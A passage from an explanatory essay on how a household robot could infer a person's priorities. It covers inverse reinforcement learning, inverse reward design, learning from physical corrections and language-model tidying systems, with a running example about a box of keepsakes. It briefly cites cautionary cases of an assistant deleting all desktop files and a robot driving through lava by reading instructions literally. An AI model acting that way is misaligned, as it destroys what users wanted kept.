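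A harder problem is that people put up with things they dislike. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. A robot could allow for this by including Bob's effort as a feature, but the mess alone would not show whether he doesn't mind it or minds it less than cleaning. The difference matters because the robot will be doing the work. Much of what people want from a household robot is probably work they have not found worth doing themselves, and in those cases the state of the home is misleading.

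Ana's storage room is an example. It is full because she has left it full, so the reward function that the robot infers from the room will favour leaving it alone, while her instruction is to clear it. Shah and colleagues combined the two by adding them:

final reward = inferred reward + λ × instructed reward

The number λ sets how much the instruction counts. If it is too low, the robot clears nothing, and if it is too high, the robot throws out the box with the rubbish. The researchers tuned λ for each method they compared, in rooms where they knew the true reward and so could measure how well a robot did. A robot in Ana's flat has no true reward to check against. Shah and Krasheninnikov call the addition a simple heuristic and would rather have the robot notice the conflict and ask.

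They also suggest separating what Alice was trying to do from what she wants to stay the same, and adding only the latter to the instruction. One person's room may not be enough to tell the two apart. People have different goals, but most don't want their vases broken, so a robot might learn such shared preferences from many people.

### Larger environments

The original algorithm goes through every possible history, which is feasible only in a room with few possible states. Lindner and colleagues sampled histories instead. They trained one neural network to predict which action came just before a given situation, and another to predict the situation before that action. From what it observes, their program simulates a possible past, then simulates forwards again using its current weights. It adjusts the weights until the two simulations match. The program also learns its own features, so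 nobody has to write them by hand.

They tested the program on simulated bodies in a physics simulator. From a single snapshot of a cheetah-like figure balancing on its front leg, including the speeds of its joints, the program learned to balance fairly well, though it sometimes fell over. Results on simpler skills were mixed. For running backwards, it scored 5,730 from one snapshot, while a much simpler program designed only to keep resembling the snapshot scored 12,443. For balancing a pendulum, it scored 303 out of 1,000 and the simpler program scored 6. Simulating the past seems worthwhile when the snapshot makes little sense without knowing how the body got there.

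The method is still far from working in a home. In the balancing test, the program looked back at most ten short time steps, because errors in the backward predictions build up. It also needed a simulator of the environment, and nobody has one that covers Ana's last eleven years. It assumes that one person produced everything it observes, but Ana shares the flat with her son.

Some research on tidying also treats a room as evidence, but without the simulation. *ConSOR* (Ramachandruni, Zuo and Chernova, 2023) describes a program that puts new objects away by looking at where the other objects already are. For instance, if the coffee and tea are on one shelf, it can put the sugar there too. Such a program can continue a pattern without working out how it arose, but it can't tell a deliberate arrangement from an accidental one.

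### Language models as a source of common knowledge

Language models are another source of the knowledge that most households share. Their training text includes a great deal about homes, so a robot can use a model to set its priors before it has any evidence about Ana. For example, a model could estimate how often a taped box at the back of a storage room holds personal papers.

*TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) was an influential early test of how much a robot can work out from common knowledge. It gave a version of GPT-3 a few examples of where a person puts things and had the model summarise them as a rule. In one case, yellow shirts and white socks went in the drawer, while dark purple and black shirts went in the closet. The model concluded that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark ones in the closet. It then applied this rule to new objects, such as navy socks.

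The researchers wrote 96 test scenarios, each with two to five places to put things and two examples for each place.

| What the language model received | New objects it put in the right place |
|---|---|
| No information about the person | 45.6% |
| The person's examples | 78.5% |
| The examples, which it first summarised as a rule | 91.2% |
| A rule that a human wrote from the examples | 97.5% |

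Guessing would be right about 30% of the time, since there were three or four places to choose from on average. General knowledge therefore helped, but a handful of examples helped much more. On a real robot, the system put away 85% of 240 objects correctly. The language model chose the right place for every object that the camera found, so the failures came from detecting and handling objects.

These scenarios followed neat rules, but real people are less consistent. For *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025), 72 people each arranged six sets of objects online, in settings such as a fridge or a pantry. In a comparison of some of the fridges with those of invented users who followed rules like TidyBot's, the real people varied more, both from one another and from one occasion to the next. A version of TidyBot that saw one of a person's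 earlier arrangements placed 44% of objects correctly. ConSOR, which uses only what is already on the shelves, placed at most 37% correctly. The researchers' own program, which gives a language model both kinds of evidence, placed 59% correctly.

Using both sources probably helps, but the programs also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate that effect. The winning program sometimes treated accidents as habits, for example when somebody had left a coffee mug in the fridge. But its score of 59% may understate its performance, because other people who judged the arrangements tolerated most differences from what the person had actually done.

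More capable models still need information about the person. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on three sets of household requests. Several responses would satisfy each request, but only one matched the user's preferences. With no information about the user, the models chose the matching response 50%, 28% and 31% of the time on the three sets. With TidyBot's method, they chose it 75%, 36% and 31% of the time.

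The users in these tests had invented preferences, so the scores don't measure how unusual real people are, but they illustrate why a better model would not help much. If someone says "bring me that soda" and there are several, general knowledge about soda doesn't show which one that person likes best. The third set contained many personal rankings like this, which may be why a few examples did not help there either.

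### Consulting a language model only when unsure

TidyBot uses a language model for everything. In *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, Collin and Ayub (2026) present APOLLO, a system that relies on a small model of the person and uses a language model only when the small model's predictions are uncertain. They train the small model from scratch for each person and place, using five earlier arrangements, and it runs on an ordinary computer.

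For each object, the personal model assigns a probability to every possible place. APOLLO then subtracts the second-highest probability from the highest. Suppose Ana's mug gets 0.48 for the shelf by the kettle and 0.40 for the drying rack. The difference of 0.08 is below 0.15, the threshold Collin and Ayub used in one of their tests, so APOLLO would query the language model. If the probabilities were 0.70 and 0.15, APOLLO would put the mug on the shelf.

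Collin and Ayub tested APOLLO on arrangements made by 72 real people and on a new set that a language model generated. The new set has whole rooms and users with unusual habits, such as keeping as much as possible on display. It also includes objects that the user would not put anywhere in the room, which APOLLO should leave unplaced.

| System | Real people: all objects | Synthetic users: all objects | Synthetic users: objects to place | Synthetic users: objects to leave unplaced |
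|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 59% | 25% | 30% | 22% |
| Personal model alone | 59% | 38% | 17% | 56% |
| APOLLO | 61% | 39% | 25% | 47% |

APOLLO is only one or two percentage points more accurate than the better of its two parts, and even that gain may be overstated, because Collin and Ayub chose the thresholds by trying different values on the models' recorded predictions. The clearer benefit is that APOLLO consulted the language model for only 23% of objects in the test with real people, which cut the estimated running time to about a quarter. Consulting it less often would also send fewer details of somebody's home to an outside company. With the synthetic users, APOLLO consulted the language model for 57% of objects, even with a lower threshold, so the personal model was often close to undecided.

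The last two columns matter most for Ana's box. The language model was better at finding a place for things but usually failed to recognise what to leave unplaced. The personal model had the opposite weakness and probably left too much unplaced. In a storage room, leaving too much alone is less serious than placing something that should be left alone. APOLLO would not always prevent the more serious mistake, because it consults the language model only when two options are nearly tied and so would not correct the personal model when it is confident and wrong.

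### What common knowledge leaves out

Suppose a language model gave the robot an accurate estimate that 30% of people in Ana's situation would rather keep the keepsakes than have the space. The robot would be right to start with a 30% probability that Ana is one of them. But it would start with the same probability for everyone in her situation, and a more precise percentage would not help it tell them apart. If it acted on the majority's preference in a hundred such homes, it would make the wrong choice in about thirty.

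Common knowledge is more useful for ruling out places where hardly anyone would want something kept, such as letters in the oven, than for explaining how people choose among the remaining places. Only 15% of the comments on placement that Fashae and colleagues collected mentioned common sense, while 60% mentioned how things fitted the space. Most people may also be the wrong group to start from, because where things belong depends partly on a person's cultural background, as Wu and colleagues note.

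The robot's prior therefore has to allow for Ana being unusual. Suppose the robot starts with a 30% probability that Ana values the keepsakes more than the space, then finds evidence that is twenty times as likely if she does as if she doesn't. The probability rises to about 90%. If the robot had started at 0.1%, because most descriptions of old boxes in storage rooms describe junk, the same evidence would raise the probability to only 2%.

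## Inferring priorities from what people do

To learn how Ana's priorities differ from those of other people in her situation, the robot can watch what she does. When she leaves the dishes to read to her son, or mends one chair and throws another out, she gives up one thing for another, which is evidence of how much each matters to her.

The usual method for learning from such choices is inverse reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function and learns behaviour that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. It needs a record of what a person did in various situations, a model of what each available action would have led to, and a rule for how people choose. Its output is a reward function, or several with a probability for each.

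### From actions to a reward function

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presented three early algorithms for inferring a reward function from behaviour. Two require knowing what the person would do in every situation, while the third uses a limited number of observed action sequences. All three assume that the person behaves optimally, but many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the one under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule selects a single reward function, but that function may not match Ana's real priorities.

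A Bayesian version keeps all the candidates. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), proceed roughly as follows:

1. Give every candidate reward function a prior probability.
2. For each candidate, work out the value of every action the person could have taken, including the rewards it would lead to later.
3. Use noisily rational choice to calculate how likely the person's actual actions would be.
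4. Multiply this by the prior, and rescale the results so that they add up to one.

In symbols, if the person took action a₁ in situation s₁, a₂ in s₂ and so on,

P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

Multiplying the probabilities from step 3 assumes that the person follows the same rule throughout, whatever happened earlier. The method also assumes that they are trying to get what they want rather than, for instance, experimenting to see what happens.

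Step 2 takes a lot of computation because each candidate requires solving a new planning problem. Ramachandran and Amir's program therefore samples candidates, moving from one reward function to a similar one so that it can reuse most of its previous plan. They also proved that a robot that must act before it knows the right reward function minimises its expected loss by planning for the probability-weighted average of the candidates. In tests on simulated agents that behaved imperfectly, their method recovered the rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's.

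*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applies the choice rule to whole sequences of actions. A sequence's probability is proportional to exp(w₁f₁ + … + wₙfₙ), where each f is now the total amount of a feature over the sequence. The program adjusts the weights until the model's average feature totals match those of the observed behaviour. The method is called "maximum entropy" because, of all the probability distributions that match, it uses the one that adds no further preferences.

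Suppose Ana runs the dishwasher on three evenings out of ten, and noise is the model's only feature. With a weight of zero on noise, the model predicts that she will run it on five. The program lowers the weight until the model predicts three, which happens at about −0.85.

Scoring whole sequences of actions instead of individual choices can change the probabilities a model assigns. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a shop, and two of them share the first street. A model that splits the probability equally at each corner gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each. Ziebart and colleagues' model scores whole routes, so it gives each one a third.

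They tested the model on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Its 22 features included miles on each type of road and the number of turns of each kind. On trips it had not trained on, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a program that always predicted the fastest route. A version that made a choice at each corner reached 77.7%, so most of the gain came from learning weights by either method. A model can predict routes well even if its weights don't describe what the drivers care about, and this test doesn't directly measure whether they do.

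### What putting the box back shows

Suppose the robot sees Ana take the old box down to reach a suitcase behind it. She has left a pile of things by the door to sort later, but she puts the box back on the shelf instead of adding it to the pile.

Under hypothesis K, on which the keepsakes matter more to her than the space, the shelf is worth 2 and the pile 0. Under S, on which the space matters more, the pile is worth 1 and the shelf 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, the robot starts from its original P(K) of 0.30 and ignores the removal firms' labels. With β = 1,

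P(shelf | K) = e² / (e² + e⁰) ≈ 0.88

P(shelf | S) = e⁰ / (e⁰ + e¹) ≈ 0.27

P(K | shelf) = 0.30 × 0.88 / (0.30 × 0.88 + 0.70 × 0.27) ≈ 0.58

Other values of β give very different answers.

| β | Chance of choosing the shelf under K | Chance of choosing the shelf under S | P(K) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.8% | 5% | 0.90 |
| 1 | 88% | 27% | 0.58 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.30 |
| −1 | 12% | 73% | 0.07 |

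A negative β describes someone who tends to choose the worse option. Few people do this in general, but someone might do it in one kind of decision, for example if they always misremember which of two keys fits a lock.

The robot saw the same action in every row of the table, but it ends up nearly sure that Ana wants the keepsakes or nearly sure that she doesn't, depending on what it assumed about how she chooses. It could instead treat β as uncertain. If it gives equal probability to β = 1 and β = 3, P(K) is 0.72, but that answer depends on the probabilities it gave to the two values.

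A wrong β is sometimes harmless because it only rescales the reward function the robot infers, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. If every weight is three times too large, the robot still makes the same plans, because they depend only on the weights' relative sizes. In the storage room, K and S fix the size of the rewards in advance, so a wrong β distorts the probabilities instead. A β with the wrong sign is harmful in both cases because it makes the robot pursue the opposite of what she wants.

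### One action, many reward functions

Even a robot that knew exactly how Ana chooses could not infer a unique reward function from her behaviour. If she never makes mistakes, her choice of the shelf fits every reward function that rates the shelf at least as high as the pile, including one that gives every outcome the same score.

Oddly, it helps to assume that people make some mistakes. If Ana returned the box to the shelf nine times out of ten, a constant reward function would fit badly because it predicts that she would do so only half the time. *Inferring Transferable Rewards* relies on this kind of randomness to identify rewards, and its theory doesn't cover people who choose with perfect consistency.

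Some of the remaining ambiguity, such as a constant added to every score, doesn't matter. Other ambiguity shrinks as the robot sees more kinds of situations. Ana may have chosen the shelf because she values the letters or because it was closer, and the robot could find out which by watching what she does when the pile is closer. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that a robot can apply what it has learned from sufficiently varied environments to a new one, even if it has not found a unique reward function.

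*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that an agent's beliefs about the world, too, can be only partly inferred from its behaviour. If Ana put the box on the shelf because she thought it held her tax records, her choice is little evidence of how much the letters matter to her.

### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

The hardest ambiguity is whether an action reflects what a person wants or a mistake she made. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, plus a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes her biases and lapses. The robot observes only the behaviour that the two produce together.

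Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the robot knows what Ana would do in every situation. Even then, it can't recover her reward function, because every reward function fits her behaviour when paired with the right planner. To prove this, they choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs what Ana does. For example, each of the following explanations predicts that the box ends up on the shelf.

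| What Ana wants | How she turns it into action |
|---|---|
| To keep the box | She mostly picks what suits her |
| To be rid of the box | She reliably picks the opposite of what suits her |
| Nothing at all | She puts things back regardless |
| To do exactly what she does | She never makes a mistake |

Scientists often face many explanations that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this does not work here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, called its Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument has four steps:

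1. Any explanation has to reproduce Ana's behaviour, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone.
2. The last two explanations in the table add almost nothing to that program, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be.
3. Anyone can turn a sensible explanation into its opposite by putting a minus sign in front of the reward function and another inside the planner. The new explanation predicts the same behaviour and is almost as short.
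4. A sensible explanation has to specify how far each of Ana's actions falls short of what she wants, which takes extra information. It is therefore probably longer than the absurd ones.

The first three steps depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language that makes any chosen explanation the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for the fourth step but do not prove it. They point out that irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for things, and affect it more for chocolate than for wine. A complete account of human error would have to include thousands of such details. Even if the fourth step is wrong, the third means that a robot relying on simplicity could not distinguish what Ana wants from what she most wants to avoid.

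In their poker example, Alice holds a strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that his hand is stronger. The two goals are exact opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call.

### Adding assumptions about people

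People often read one another's intentions correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it. A robot cannot learn these beliefs from observed behaviour alone, so a designer has to supply them.

One such assumption is that Ana's actions usually serve her wants better than random actions would, which rules out the theory that she reliably does the opposite of what she wants. When Armstrong posted an informal version of the argument online, a reader objected that obvious assumptions like this might be enough. The reader had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich, and this seemed a good reason to reject any theory that the reader had wanted to be stabbed. Armstrong replied that any particular absurd theory is easy to reject, but that a huge number would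 remain, and ruling them all out would take about as much information as writing down the right answer.

For a household robot, the reader seems mostly right about the absurd theories, but the ordinary ones are harder to tell apart. Ana may have left the box unsorted because she doesn't care about it, or because she puts off anything that might upset her. Either would be normal for a sensible person, so assuming she is sensible doesn't show which explanation is right.

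*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more philosophical objection, that no amount of data about what people choose can show what they ought to choose. A designer can assume that values are a reward function and estimate that function from data, but the assumption is itself a claim about values. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to derive morality from behaviour. The robot's task is more modest, because what matters to Ana is a fact about her. But the robot still has to decide which of her choices to treat as mistakes, and it can't settle that from her choices alone.

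Other kinds of evidence can help. In the poker case, someone who could see how Alice reached her decision might be able to tell whether she was thinking about the cards or about Bob. The robot cannot observe Ana's reasoning, but it can ask about her reasons, and her answers are evidence that her movements do not provide. It still needs assumptions to interpret those answers, because people are not always right about their own reasons.

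### Learning how a person errs

A robot might learn the pattern of mistakes people make instead of assuming one. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using a neural network as the planner.

They had to add assumptions to get round Armstrong and Mindermann's result. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and then tried two further assumptions separately. In one version, the program was given the person's rewards for some tasks. It used those tasks to learn how the person plans, and then inferred the rewards in the others. In the other version, the program was given no rewards. It started with a planner trained to choose optimally, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

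In the tests, twelve kinds of simulated people moved through small mazes in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some chose perfectly, while others looked only a few steps ahead, misjudged risks or gave in to nearby temptations. Half of the twelve kinds also had some randomness in their choices. The program then planned with the rewards it had inferred, and the researchers measured what share of the greatest possible reward it collected.

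| What the program did | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed that people choose optimally | 67% |
| Assumed noisily rational choice | 80% |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, starting near optimal | 85–86% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, with no such start | −4% and 3% in two versions |

Learning people's errors therefore helped, but only with an extra assumption. The version that scored 3% predicted what people would do in new mazes better than any other version, for all twelve kinds of person, yet it learned almost nothing about what they wanted. In an interview with Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, Shah explained that the planner and the reward function fit the behaviour as a pair, but the reward function on its own is close to arbitrary.

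The network was also a mediocre planner. When the simulated person chose perfectly, an exact planning program collected 98% of the possible reward, while the learned planners collected about 87%. But the exact program was built on the assumption that people choose almost perfectly, and its score fell to 9% when the person chose noisily. Shah and colleagues conclude that robots will need to combine what is already known about human biases with some freedom to learn.

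Ana's robot would have far less to learn from than the researchers' program, which received 8,000 demonstrations, each specifying what the simulated person would do in every part of a maze. The researchers also admit that people probably have different biases in different tasks. Ana, for example, may make good decisions about groceries but poor ones about anything that belonged to her grandmother.

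The robot would do best to start by measuring a person's errors when it already knows what she wants, such as when she is looking for her keys. Filan mentions that economists create such occasions by paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning, so they are worth exactly twice as much as one to anyone who maximises expected utility, however much or little that person cares about money. Few people will want to run lotteries at home, but the robot can still measure errors there during tasks with a clear goal.

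### Ordinary causes of wrong readings

A robot's model of Ana will be wrong in some respects whatever its designers do. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that, outside very narrow domains, nobody can realistically remove all the ambiguity or all the errors in the model. Inverse reinforcement learning does not flag these errors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the method still produces a well-defined reward function when the model of behaviour is wrong, but that function may not be the person's own.

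A robot can misjudge what matters to a person if it thinks she chose not to do something that she was unable to do. Steinhardt and Evans (2017), in *Model Misspecification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a program which makes this mistake may conclude that the person strongly values not doing that thing. If Ana keeps her old sofa because she can't afford a new one, a robot that ignores her budget may conclude that she is fond of it. If she keeps a broken lamp because she has no car to take it to the recycling centre, the robot may think she treasures it.

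Physical limits work in the same way. Suppose the sorting pile is on the floor, Ana has a bad back, and having to bend down lowers an option's value to her by 2 on the robot's scale. The pile is then worth −1 to her under S, so she would probably choose the shelf even if she wanted the space. She might also never have noticed the pile. The next table shows how much these possibilities change the earlier calculation, with β = 1 throughout.

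| What the robot assumes | P(K) after Ana chooses the shelf |
|---|---|
| She considered both places, and they were equally easy to reach | 0.58 |
| There is an even chance that she didn't notice the pile | 0.39 |
| Bending down to the pile costs her 2 | 0.37 |
| The pile was full, so she had to use the shelf | 0.30 |

Each of these facts gives her another reason to choose the shelf, which makes the choice weaker evidence about the letters. A robot that ignores them will be too confident in what it infers from her choice.

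Ignorance can also make people seem to want things they don't. Steinhardt and Evans describe somebody who walks to a café that has already closed. A program that assumes the person knew this will infer that they wanted a walk. The robot may also lack information that the person had, which can make a good decision look like a poor one. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the person's actions optimal. If Ana's choices would make sense had she read a label on the far side of the box, the robot has a reason to look there before deciding that she was careless.

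Limited attention is harder to account for. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulates a driver who doesn't notice everything on the road. A standard program could not reproduce the driver's behaviour, even when allowed to add extra rewards and adjust how random and short-sighted it assumed the driver to be. People in a cluttered storage room presumably overlook things too, and a robot that assumes they see everything may mistake each oversight for a preference.

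Habit poses a different problem, because it makes one decision look like many. *Habits and goals in synergy* (2023) describes a person who moves a mug with their usual grip, though other grips would work. Suppose the robot has watched Ana return the box to its shelf five times. If it treats these as five separate decisions with β = 1, P(K) rises to 0.99. If she decided once and has returned it out of habit since then, the right figure is still 0.58. People also combine actions into routines, and *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) warns that a program that ignores this may infer badly wrong values to explain the individual steps. A robot can learn a routine well enough to predict what Ana will do each morning without learning why she does it.

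People's habits also change as they find out what suits them. Most methods, including those that allow for errors, assume that a person's way of choosing stays fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) instead studies someone who is still learning what is best. If Ana has just moved the kettle for the third time this month, the robot should give her latest arrangement more weight than the first two.

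Irrational behavior can reveal what a person wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a simulated person who must pass a dangerous hole to reach either of two rewards. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so their behavior reveals nothing about the preference. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward. A program that knows about the optimism learns more from the optimist than from the rational person.

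Procrastination can mislead a robot for a long time. Steinhardt and Evans imagine Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious but important task and leaves it until the last day. A perfectly rational person would do it on the first day or never, because finishing it is worth slightly less with each day of delay. After observing Alice wait for six days, a program that assumed she chose rationally, with some random noise, was very confident that she didn't care about the task. A program that also allowed for her overvaluing the present never became confident of this. Similarly, if Ana tends to put off sad or tedious jobs, she might well have left the box shut for eleven years whether or not the letters mattered to her.

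## Reading instructions and corrections as evidence

Ana also talks to the robot, and it might quickly learn from what she says something it could not learn from watching her for a year. If she says "clear the storage room", the robot can treat the sentence as its objective, so that an emptier room is always better and nothing else counts. Or it can treat the sentence as evidence about what Ana wants and combine it with everything else it knows about her.

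Taking instructions literally can cause trouble for software too. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of an assistant that is asked to clean up a user's desktop and deletes all the files on it.

### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function an engineer writes as evidence of what she wants. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects it to meet only dirt and grass, so her reward function covers only those. If the robot then meets lava and takes her function literally, it will drive through the lava whenever that is the shortest route.

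A stated objective, they argue, is informative only about the situations its author had in mind. Alice chose her reward function because it leads to good behaviour on dirt and grass. A function with a heavy penalty for lava would have led to the same behaviour there, so the fact that she left lava out is no evidence that she doesn't mind it. In symbols,

P(stated objective | true objective) ∝ exp(β × V)

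where V is the true reward that the robot could expect to collect by following the stated objective in the environment its author expected. This is noisily rational choice applied to writing objectives: people are more likely to write ones that would work well where they expect the robot to go. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer the true objective from the stated one.

Suppose the robot thinks a square of lava may be worth −10, 0 or +10 to Alice, each with a probability of one third. She expected no lava, so V is the same in all three cases and the probabilities don't change. But the robot can be fairly sure that she doesn't like grass, because if she did, an objective that avoids it would have served her badly in the environment she expected.

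The average of lava's possible rewards, −10, 0 and +10, is 0, so a robot that planned for the average would drive through the lava just as the literal one does. Ramachandran and Amir proved that planning for the average minimises expected loss, but that depends on the probabilities being right, and an unknown surface is more likely to wreck a robot than to help it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot assume the worst instead. It samples several reward functions that Alice might have meant, scores each square by the least favourable of them, and takes the path with the best total. Lava then counts as −10, so the robot goes round it.

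The researchers tested this in simulated maps. Alice had in mind a map that was 70% dirt and 30% grass, but the test maps were 5% lava. In the simple versions, the robot reliably avoided the lava and did much better than one that took the objective literally.

In one version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed on the map Alice expected. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The robot could not tell which sensor Alice's objective depended on, so it went to a target that both sensors recognised. The same ambiguity could arise in Ana's home. If all the cardboard she had in mind was rubbish, her order to throw out the cardboard doesn't show whether she wants to get rid of cardboard or rubbish, and the box of letters is cardboard but not rubbish.

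The researchers also removed the lava feature and gave the robot 50 raw measurements of each square. The robot still avoided lava when the objective applied directly to the measurements. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. It then had to infer what Alice meant from paths planned on those labels, which made it harder to work out what it should be unsure about. Similarly, if the software behind Ana's robot's camera labels every old box "packaging" before the robot considers what the box is worth, the robot has no reason to hesitate.

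A robot that assumes the worst also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. Alice was simulated, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not test their method on objectives written by real people, whose omissions are probably less random than the formula assumes.

### What the order shows about the box

The robot already took into account that Ana wants the room cleared when it set its prior of 0.3. Seeing her put the box back on the shelf raised P(K) to 0.58. The robot has not yet considered that she made no exception for the box when she gave the order.

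Suppose she was thinking only of the empty cartons from a recent delivery. She would then have given the same order whether or not the letters matter more to her than the space. If the probability of the order is 0.9 either way,

P(K | order) = 0.58 × 0.9 / (0.58 × 0.9 + 0.42 × 0.9) = 0.58

and the robot has learned nothing about the letters. A literal reading would treat the keepsakes as worth nothing, and the box would go out with the cartons.

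The order is stronger evidence of what she values if she had the box in mind. If she valued the letters more than the space, she would probably have told the robot to leave the box alone. So suppose the chance that she gives the order without an exception falls to 0.2 under K and stays at 0.9 under S.

| What Ana was thinking of | P(K) after the order |
|---|---|
| Only the empty cartons | 0.58 |
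| The cartons, with a 30% chance that she also remembered the box | 0.51 |
| The cartons and the box | 0.23 |

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up to the lava study, lists what the method assumes is known: the environment the engineer expected, the objectives they could have chosen, and what the robot would do with each. An engineer can record the test maps, but nobody records what Ana has in mind when she speaks, so the robot has to guess. She probably wasn't thinking of the box if she gave the order from the sofa after tripping over a carton, but she may have been if she was standing in front of the shelf.

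### Pushes, undone actions and "not there"

When Ana corrects the robot, she is at least looking at what she is correcting. Most robot arms waste the information in a correction. They use a method called impedance control, which lets the arm give way when somebody pushes it and then returns it to its original path. If the arm is carrying a mug too high above the table, the person has to keep pushing it down until it finishes the movement.

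Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), treated a push as evidence that the robot had the wrong weights. Their arm responds as follows:

1. Bend the rest of the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push, as an estimate of the path the person wanted.
2. Add up each feature along both paths.
3. Adjust the weights by the difference.
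4. Plan the rest of the movement again with the new weights.

Step 3 is

new weights = old weights + α × (features of the wanted path − features of the planned path)

where α sets how much one push counts. If the mug's height adds up to 8 along the planned path and 5 along the wanted one, and α is 0.1, the weight on height falls by 0.3. The arm then carries the mug lower even after the person lets go.

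Ten people with technical backgrounds tried this on a real arm carrying a cup. The arm started with the wrong weights in each of three tasks, so it tilted the cup, lifted it too high or passed it over a laptop. Each person did every task twice with the learning arm and twice with impedance control. With the learning arm, they used significantly less force and spent less time pushing, and the cup's path was closer to the right one. On a seven-point scale for whether the robot understood what they wanted, the learning arm averaged 5.1 and impedance control averaged 1.7. But people did not find the learning arm any easier to predict.

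The study is good evidence that a robot takes less work to correct if it learns from pushes, but weaker evidence that the robot can find out what people want. The researchers chose the right path themselves and showed it to the participants. The arm also had only two features in each task, its speed and the one that needed correcting, so it had few chances to misread a push.

A robot is more likely to misread a correction when it has more features to consider. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) points out that it is hard to push an arm with many joints so that only one feature changes. If Ana pushes the mug down and it also moves closer to her laptop, the robot may learn that she likes mugs near laptops. The researchers call this unintended learning. Their solution is to update only the feature the person was most likely trying to correct, although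 this discards information when someone wants to change two features at once.

A push can also look wrong on its own because it is part of a series. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) describes a robot that carries a bag between its two arms. A person pushes one arm away from a hat in its way, which moves that arm closer to the other. If the robot interprets this push alone, it concludes that the person wants it to squeeze the bag. The paper's method interprets each push together with the others in the series.

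Ana can also correct the robot by undoing what it did. If it puts the kettle in a cupboard and she moves it back to the counter, she may prefer the counter to the cupboard enough to make the effort, or she may only be making tea. The robot will learn more by checking whether the kettle is still on the counter that evening.

A spoken correction such as "not there" is even more ambiguous. Suppose the robot puts a folding chair by the front door and Ana says "not there". She may want nothing by the door, she may want that chair somewhere else, or she may be expecting visitors. All three explain her words equally well, so the robot's probabilities for them stay where they were, say at 50%, 30% and 20%. The next morning, after any visitors have gone, the robot leaves a bag of recycling in the same spot, and Ana sees it and says nothing. Suppose the chance that she would say nothing is 10% if she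 wants nothing by the door and 90% otherwise.

| What "not there" meant | Before the recycling | After the recycling |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing should stand by the door | 50% | 10% |
| The chair belongs somewhere else | 30% | 54% |
| The visitors were coming | 20% | 36% |

If the robot had immediately stored the most likely explanation as a rule, it would never have left the recycling there or found out that the rule was wrong. A robot that over-generalises from one correction can therefore keep its mistake for a long time, because it avoids the situations in which Ana's response would reveal the mistake.

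### One formula for many kinds of evidence

Demonstrations, pushes and instructions look very different, but Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that a robot can interpret them all with the same formula. It needs to know what else the person could have done, and what robot behaviour each of those options stands for. Then

P(choice | R) = exp(β × R(choice)) / Σ exp(β × R(option))

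where R(option) is the reward for the behaviour that an option stands for, and the sum covers all the options.

| Evidence | What the person could have done | What their choice stands for |
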